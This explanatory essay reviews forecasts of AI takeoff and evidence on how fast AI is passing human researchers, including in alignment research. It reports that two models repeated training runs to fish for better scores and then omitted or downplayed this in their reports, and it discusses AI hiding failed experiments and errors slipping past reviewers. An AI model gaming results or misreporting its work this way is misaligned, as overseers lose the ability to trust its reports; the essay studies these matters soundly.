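Results from 2026 fit a limited version of this explanation. AI has gone furthest beyond people in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and a model can learn from its own attempts instead of copying human ones. In creative work, which has no such check, models have become more alike and the best people may still be ahead. Persuasion fits less well, though AI's advantage there came mostly from volume.

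A second explanation is that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. A model trained on far more text than anyone could read can do well on many tasks even if it is not very intelligent, just as a mediocre student may pass an exam by memorising the textbook. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so the model takes years to cross a range that a more intelligent system would cross quickly. Supporters of this explanation point out that a person learns much more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does.

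This comparison is weaker than it seems. Developers have had little reason to make programs learn from few games, since a program can easily play millions against itself. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally need fewer examples. The commenter who proposed the explanation also wondered whether intelligence might just be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case knowledge could not be a substitute for intelligence.

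Others pointed to the jagged profile, which Alexander had already considered in 2017. A model's average may stay within the human range for years even if it spends little time there in any one skill. The evidence partly supports this. Models moved through the range quickly in virology and contest programming, while the lab's single scale, which averages many skills, gives about five years. Some commenters went further and doubted that AI had matched even the worst professionals at working independently for long periods. If so, AI had hardly begun to cross the range for whole jobs.

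One commenter argued that current models lack something that makes human minds general, but expected a later AI that has it to go from idiot to Einstein almost at once. Nothing today's models do could count for or against this prediction, so the argument has to rest on how similar human brains are to one another, which is weak evidence that AI would cross the human range quickly.

Some people thought a few years was short enough to prove the chart right. They noted that many experts said until late 2024 that language models could not reason at all, and that eight months later two systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. One commenter would have called the curve nearly vertical even if crossing the human range took another ten years.

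That is reasonable by the standards of AI's history, but it isn't what Yudkowsky had predicted. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected capability to rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which is consistent with the one month he gave in a book chapter that year. If o1 counts as the village idiot and the Navier–Stokes proof as the work of an Einstein, AI took two years to cross that range in mathematics, the field where it has moved fastest.

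Whether such systems take a month or two years to move through the human range matters to anyone who wants to study them along the way. In a month, developers might release one new model. On the virology test alone, six models in turn set new records over 17 months, and researchers could examine each before the next one came out.

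## How do takeoff forecasts use the gap between median and top researchers?

Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on the gap between the median and best researchers at a leading AI company, which is a short stretch of the human range. Once AI has crossed this gap, the company no longer needs people to do its research, and they no longer determine how quickly better AIs arrive.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It uses the gap between median and top researchers both to define superintelligence and to calculate how quickly AI will reach it.

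### From automated coder to superintelligence

The model divides AI research into two skills. Coding determines how fast a company can carry out experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. AI then passes three milestones:

1. An automated coder can replace the company's whole coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher also has the research taste of the company's best human researcher, which makes all the human researchers obsolete.
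3. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median.

The gap in the third definition is in SDs:

superintelligent researcher − best researcher = 2 × (best researcher − median researcher)

In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 SDs above the median, so the superintelligent researcher is 9.3 SDs above it. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10^20 would rank that high, and far fewer than 10^20 people have ever lived. Like Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project imagines additional Earths to give such ranks meaning.

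The project also uses this gap to define artificial superintelligence, as an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The threshold depends on the comparison group. In a company of 100, the best researcher is only about 2.3 SDs above the median, which would put a superintelligent researcher at 7 SDs instead of 9.3. To make professions comparable, the project defines the "median professional" as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.

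Forecasts for the first milestone have moved around a lot. The original model extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one uncertain parameter could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put this factor at 2 and guessed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20, then

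months until the automated coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21

which gives the spring of 2028. Even the starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average factor of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, whereas a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its own result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

### The value of an SD of taste

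In the model, a researcher's taste is the value they get from each experiment they select. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, and the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. That implies a σ of 0.42 (the natural logarithm of 3.7, divided by 3.1), so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The evidence for the 3.7 is a survey of 12 people, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. It is at least close to the ratios for programmers on the Software Engineering Institute's course (4.3) and for scientists' *Q* (4.1), though neither ratio measures how well people choose experiments.

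The same survey weakly tests the assumption that taste grows exponentially with SDs, meaning that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor near the top of the profession as lower down. The project compared the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. The typical ratio was 1.01 if the answers referred to a company of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if they referred to a company of 100. Exponential growth therefore fits the respondents' opinions about human researchers, but they had no experience of research taste beyond the human range.

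The model needs the assumption to hold there too. If three SDs multiply taste by 3.7, a researcher nine SDs above the median would have

3.7^(9/3) = 3.7³ ≈ 50

times the median researcher's taste. Nobody knows whether such a researcher could find experiments 50 times as valuable. Suppose the best experiment that anyone could run this week would teach the company ten times as much as the one a median researcher would choose. No amount of taste could then be worth more than a factor of ten this week.

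The model partly allows for this by setting an upper limit on taste. As an AI approaches the limit, each further SD adds less, so taste grows more slowly than the exponential formula implies. The limit makes little difference around the human range. The project says the limit slows progress somewhat on the way to superintelligence but usually doesn't change the length of takeoff much.

### Why a larger gap speeds up takeoff

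Better taste matters so much in the model because AI uses it to produce the next AI. In simplified form:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. The exponent β describes how much harder new improvements are to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

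Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, β is 0.315. After a tenfold rise in software efficiency, the company therefore needs 2.1 times as much research effort (10 to the power 0.315) to keep improving at the same rate. The tenfold rise also improves the AI's taste by about 1.35 SDs, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM. Since each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, the AI's taste becomes 1.8 times as good. This is less than the required 2.1, so progress from taste alone slows, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before.

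A larger gap between the median and the best researcher would change this, because each SD the AI gains would be worth more. The next table varies the gap and keeps Lifland's other settings. It assumes that AI already does all the research and that the company adds no computing power.

| Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | Effect of tenfold software efficiency on AI's taste | Time for each doubling of research speed, compared with the previous one |
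|---|---|---|
| 2 times | × 1.4 | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 times | × 1.8 | 1.2 times as long |
| 5.3 times | × 2.1 | Equally long |
| 10 times | × 2.7 | 0.8 times as long |

Above a ratio of about 5.3, each doubling is faster than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. So although a heavy tail can make AI take longer to cross the human range, it shortens takeoff if AI gains standard deviations at a steady rate per order of magnitude and does its own research.

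The model's authors have estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold. By August 2026, Lifland thought that the best researcher had 4 times the median researcher's taste and that AI gained 2.3 SDs of taste in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. Kokotajlo's figures were 4 times and 3 SDs, and those of their colleague Brendan Halstead were 4.35 times and 2.69 SDs. With β still at 0.315, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last on Lifland's figures, 11% less time on Kokotajlo's and 8% less on Halstead's. Lifland had raised both of his figures slightly because of unpublished tests of AI's research judgement.

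### Two other takeoff models

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already used the human gap in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. For each step between two milestones, they first estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI or more computing power for training. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the beginning and end of the step.

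| Step | Time with only human researchers | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

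The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure of these figures. Their 80% intervals ran from 2.3 to 380 years of human work for the second step and from 2.4 to a million years for the third.

In that forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, compared with 1.2 times in the median case of the later model. If the first doubling takes six months, a 16-fold speed-up (four doublings) takes 15 months at the 0.7 ratio and 32 months at the 1.2 ratio. The difference in taste between the best human researcher and a superintelligent one is slightly smaller than 16-fold, at about 14-fold (3.7²).

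The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. In the new model, that estimate draws on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. If AI crosses the range more slowly in research taste than in those skills, perhaps because taste is harder to grade, the model will overestimate takeoff speed.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden examine whether AI could improve itself faster and faster without additional computing power. They rely mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They count every improvement in AI researchers' ability as an increase in the number of researchers.

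The number of median researchers needed to match one top researcher depends on how well extra workers can share the work. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of workers, someone 3.7 times as good as the median researcher is worth 3.7², or about 14, median researchers. If workers get in each other's way more, so that speed rises with their number to the power of 0.3, the same person is worth about 78.

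The AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste. One reason to agree is that 14 median researchers must share the same computing power, and may spend it on 14 mediocre experiments. Davidson and Houlden's approach has the advantage of using efficiency trends from published results, while estimates of the value of taste come from a small survey.

### The forecasts of December 2025

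With Lifland's settings, 38% of the model's runs had a taste-only singularity. The median run took about five years to get from automated coder to superintelligence, but many were much faster:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the probabilities mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the rest of the economy. He also thought companies with a vast supply of AI labour might switch to research that needs less computing power. His median for this interval was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half.

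These intervals begin when coding is fully automated rather than when AI matches the median researcher, so they contain only part of the crossing from median to top researcher. The better the AI's research taste is by then, the less of the crossing they contain. If the automated coder already has the taste of the best researcher, the crossing ends before the interval begins.

Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecast less than its forecast of when the automated coder would arrive, and he didn't expect to see much evidence about takeoff within the next year.

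### Evidence from Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to assess whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

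The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4.

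METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's contribution alone would give

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old pace. Outsiders cannot check the most important step in this argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

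In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, co-author of the 2021 review of human performance, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

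The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't show where Claude falls in the human range. A model might lead a quarter of the work because it matches the best researchers on that part, or because that part is easy enough for a below-average researcher.

### A shorter last stretch

An AI affects the pace of research more and more as it moves through the human range. In the model, it replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average over its whole research staff, human and AI. With the December settings, an AI at the level of the median researcher raises this average by only 12%. At the level of the best in ten it raises it by about 60%, and at the level of the best in 1,000 it more than triples it. (This average may undervalue the best people, who often choose the direction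 for everyone else.)

The extra speed shortens the time AI needs to close the rest of the gap. If AI gains 2.3 standard deviations of research taste a year at the 2025 pace, it goes from the level of the median researcher to that of the best of 1,000 in 16 months. At 1.9 times that pace, it takes between eight and nine months.

If research keeps speeding up as AI moves from the median researcher's level to the top, each SD takes less time than the one before. Suppose research runs at twice the 2025 pace while AI gains its first SD above the median, three times during the second, and four times during the third. The three SDs would take 2.6, 1.7 and 1.3 months, or less than six months altogether. People who expected the later SDs to take as long as the first would prepare too slowly.

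The latest forecast implies a crossing of about this length. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the median run, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and becomes a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027, a crossing of five months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings had put AI at the median researcher's level in about May 2030.

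Simpler methods gave later dates. Linearly extrapolating the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. After weighing all of this, every member of the team expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028.

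Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Under his version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, such a large acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance. An outcome that was so unlikely under the model is evidence against the model as well as for faster progress. The runs that remain after filtering may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

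### Experiments and goals that are hard to measure

A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow all of this down. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in their 2025 forecast that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but research as a whole only fivefold, because people would still have to decide what to do next and wait for experiments to run. The later model's estimate of the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200.

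Better taste partly makes up for the shortage, since the company learns more from each experiment it runs. But researchers acquire taste from experiments, and what they have learned may become outdated as the field changes. If so, an AI that reads every textbook and interviews every expert would get a large one-time improvement, then need new experiments to keep its judgement current.

Growth in computing power might also explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out growth in training compute as a major cause, but that growth in compute for experiments is still a likely one. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be a factor of 1.45 rather than 1.7, and the model's forecasts would move later.

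Tadepalli also objects to treating expert-level AI in every field as the next step after a superhuman AI researcher. AI companies can run experiments on AI in their own data centres, but training an AI to match the best surgeon or diplomat may require data that only comes from working in hospitals and embassies. METR studied how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, so we can't use its report to estimate how long that later step will take.

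The same difficulty may arise within AI research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides research taste into two kinds. One is knowing which improvements in small experiments will carry over to large models, which a company can check by training the large model. The other is knowing whether a higher score reflects something people value, which is much harder to check. In a variant of the AI Futures Model, the first kind of taste grows by 3 SDs in a year of progress at the 2025 pace, but the second grows by only 0.5 SDs. AI then matches the top experts at virtually everything in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when both kinds grow by 3 SDs.

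## How far has AI come on the skills that alignment research needs?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it is ordinary technical work, such as writing code, training models and running experiments. But researchers also have to decide which dangers to study, which proposals deserve months of effort, and whether a model that behaves well in a test would behave well outside the test. AI has moved much further through the human range on the technical work than on these decisions.

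### Checkable and uncheckable skills

A skill is checkable if someone can tell quickly and with little effort whether an attempt has succeeded. Tests can show whether a program works as specified, and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. A choice of research problem is hard to check because its value may take years to become clear. *TastyBench* (2025) calls the skill of choosing problems strategic taste and separates it from tactical taste, the skill of choosing how to solve them. Tactical taste is easier to check because anyone can see which approaches solve the problem.

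Developers can train checkable skills by trial and error, but other skills need feedback from experts, which is expensive and sometimes wrong. Being able to check answers also helps after training. Suppose an AI solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in 100. If a computer can recognise a correct solution, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. If nobody can recognise it, picking one of the 300 answers still gives only a 1% chance of being right.

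AI may therefore pass the best researchers at a checkable skill before it reaches the median researcher at an uncheckable one. Similarly, the AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Fixing known failures

The most encouraging result for automated alignment research comes from a checkable task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, and tried them out for up to 48 hours. They saw one another's results but never the test questions. On each benchmark, their score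 was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that brought no improvement on at least one of them scored zero overall, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was rejected.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each of the five agents, 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

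The comparison gives the AI an advantage because the researchers handed in an idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random errors with a standard deviation of two points would typically make the highest-scoring one look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people choose the benchmarks, then refine the promising methods that AI finds.

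The gains weren't all luck, since the leading methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to the results. So the AI did not need a person to set its direction on these failures, though people had already chosen the failures and decided how to measure them.

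The study's August 2026 version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It contrasts these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Nobody has a benchmark that the agents could use to check whether they had solved those problems.

### Designing experiments

Between fixing a known failure and choosing a problem lies the design of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this separately from coding. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same for everyone, writes the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions on eight tasks, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The best human attempt at each task set the standard:

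compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score divided by the time the model took to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert did in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.4. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

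The human standard is based on only about three experts per task, so it is well below the best in the field. If researchers differ as much as the AI Futures Project's 3.7-fold estimate implies, the best of three experts is typically 1.4 times as good as the median. Opus 5.5 would then be about 3.3 times as good as the median expert, close to the best of 1,000. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 1.6 to 6 times the median.

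How fast models are improving depends on the measure. The compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. A 3.7-fold gap would take less than six months to close at the recent pace and over two years at the earlier one. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 15 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because gains get smaller as work on a task continues. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a slightly better model may reach the same score in half the time.

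Jaffe and Sherburn also put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI's taste improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks designed to be easy to score.

To test how much the scoring matters, they told two models on four tasks that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison had seen their own scores. The test is still relevant because research on a poorly understood danger usually has no score.

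Models were also worse than people at interpreting noisy results. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An alignment researcher who rarely repeated experiments might report that a new training method reduces deception when the measured drop was only random variation.

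### Inventing methods

AI may still be unable to produce a result even when the result can be checked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, which humans developed, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a clear measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

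GPT-5.6 Sol's result would be 35% on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training down and seems to have come mostly from earlier work. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match it. This suggests they had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye could catch this because they had the records and knew what a real success looked like.

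In *TasteVal*, too, none of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a novel component. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined known techniques. Typical experts with a few days to work don't invent much, so AI can match them without being inventive. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives one example of progress through better execution and one of progress through invention. An AI system improved a piece of chip code by more than 15% over the best human version by carrying out a similar strategy better. Muon, a new way of updating a model during training, came from human research and cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. If the best researchers stand out mainly by inventing things like Muon, AI could match the median researcher quickly and then take much longer to match the best.

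### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further and tested agents without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the results as if for a leading conference. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI usage and additional money for chips.

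The AI systems did all the engineering, including debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with first ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches. But both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for faults that the human reviewers later found too, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

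This reviewer's performance doesn't show that AI can judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models might do better. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5's multiplier was about three times Opus 4.8's 0.84.

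### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces the only direct test of judgment in safety research, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation. The test is built from the opinions of ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI wrote 135 research proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

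From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one to the other, meaning the scores differed by at least two points and the researcher was strongly confident in both. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred, so guessing gives 50%. To estimate how well an expert would do, they checked the preferences against scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores matched the preferences 77% of the time.

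Fable 5, the best of 19 models, reached 60%, and all the others were within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60% could be luck, because the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60% on 92 pairs. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

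The larger problem is that the researchers' first judgments of proposals written for the same question agreed only 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only where the researchers were confident, so the 77% estimate describes the clearest cases rather than the accuracy of safety researchers in general.

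A simple model gives an idea of what 53% implies. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement of 53% gives a *p* of 62%, so the typical researcher would be right only slightly more often than chance. This is an average over ten people, so it doesn't show how much better the best of them is. To measure that, we would need a standard other than their colleagues' opinions, such as which projects turned out to be valuable.

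Without such a standard, the test could even penalise the best judges. In transcripts of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations (for instance, about whether a technique would work on other models), 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. A researcher with unusually accurate expectations would disagree with the majority and lose points, as would an AI that was better than all the researchers.

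More time might have produced more agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and objected that Fable 5 had little time to think and no web search. In practice, a researcher might spend days checking whether an idea is sound before committing months to it.

A larger test, covering general AI research, also finds that models are poor judges of research proposals. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues asked 12 models to assess 1,099 proposals drawn from conference submissions. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time, and telling them to be stricter mostly made them reject good ones instead.

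AI companies describe their own experience more favourably. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. AI could still judge proposals poorly if most of these decisions are small. For example, a project may involve one decision about what to study and hundreds about experiment settings.

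We therefore can't estimate a crossing time for judging safety research. On the available test, AI still scores below the experts, its scores show no clear trend, and we don't know how far the best expert is above the median one.

### What the crossing time would allow

If AI took five years to go from matching the median alignment researcher at the whole job to matching the best, there would be time for trial and error. A company could discover that its AI hides failed experiments, change the training, and check whether the next few models still do it. Research projects in Anthropic's Fellows Program last four months, so five years is enough time for 15 in a row. People would also have years to learn when the AI's advice is good, while the best researchers could still spot its mistakes.

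If AI took five months to go from matching the median researcher to matching the best, as in the AI Futures Project's median run, there would be time for one such project. By the time researchers understood how the median-level AI goes wrong, the company would be using one that matched the best researchers. The company would have to decide whether to trust the newer AI's judgment with hardly any record of its performance.

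AI labour would make up for some of the lost time. In five months, a company could run more than 500 searches like those of Chen and colleagues' agents one after another, and it could run many at once. Even a median-level AI could build tests, repeat other people's experiments and search for flaws in monitoring systems on a larger scale than today's researchers can manage. But extra labour does little to speed up work that depends on scarce human judgment, or on waiting to see how a model behaves after months of use.

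### Can many median researchers replace a top one?

If research returns are heavy-tailed, a long period with median-level AI may be less useful than it sounds. Enough AI copies would outdo the best people on work that can be divided among them, but some problems may need a single exceptional idea.

Suppose that each researcher's ideas vary in quality by one SD around their own average, and that solving a certain problem takes an idea at least four SDs better than the median researcher's average. The median researcher would have such an idea about once in 32,000 attempts, and a researcher whose average is two SDs higher would have one about every 44 attempts. Replacing the better researcher would therefore take over 700 median researchers.

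AI copies could quickly produce 32,000 ideas, but then someone has to find the good one. A judge that, like the models in *SoundnessBench*, approved 74% of the weak ideas would leave about 23,000 of them to test. A far better judge that approved only 1% of them would still leave about 300, and testing each one might take months.

When solutions to a problem can be checked automatically, a computer can pick out the good ones from many attempts, which is roughly how Chen and colleagues' agents beat the human researchers. Quantity can therefore make up for much of the best people's advantage in fixing well-understood failures. It helps much less with work like choosing problems, where a median-level AI would need a top researcher to pick out its best ideas. For that work, fast progress in AI judgment would help more than a long period with many mediocre AI researchers.

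### Dangerous skills before judgment

A long crossing of the human range is also less reassuring if AI becomes dangerous early in it. Developers can train many dangerous skills, or closely related ones, by trial and error because the results can be checked. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. AI is already better than elite debaters at changing people's opinions in text chats, but its accuracy in judging safety proposals is close to chance.

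These skills also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matches what the leading closed models could do in cybersecurity six to seven months earlier. If AI took five years to go from median to top alignment researcher, a dangerous skill that appeared in the first year could be publicly available for over three years before AI reached the top level.

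The same imbalance may affect research itself. Capabilities research often comes with a score, but much of alignment research doesn't, so AI could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) adds that an automated researcher's errors can get past human reviewers on tasks that are hard to supervise. A company might then take a growing number of reassuring but wrong results as evidence that its next model is safe.

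Checkable skills can also help defenders. The skills used to break into computers are useful for finding and repairing their weaknesses. Fixing known failures in AI systems could make the AI that does later research more honest, but how much this helps depends on whether people already know how to measure the worst failures.

The time between AI mastering one skill and mastering another may matter more for safety than how long it takes to go from median to best human performance in either. Suppose AI goes from the level of the median human hacker to that of the best during 2027, and makes the same progress in judging alignment research during 2030. Each advance takes a year, but for three years the world has AI that hacks as well as the best humans and no AI that judges alignment research equally well. Developers could shorten this period by holding back AI's hacking ability or by finding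 better ways to train and test its judgment.
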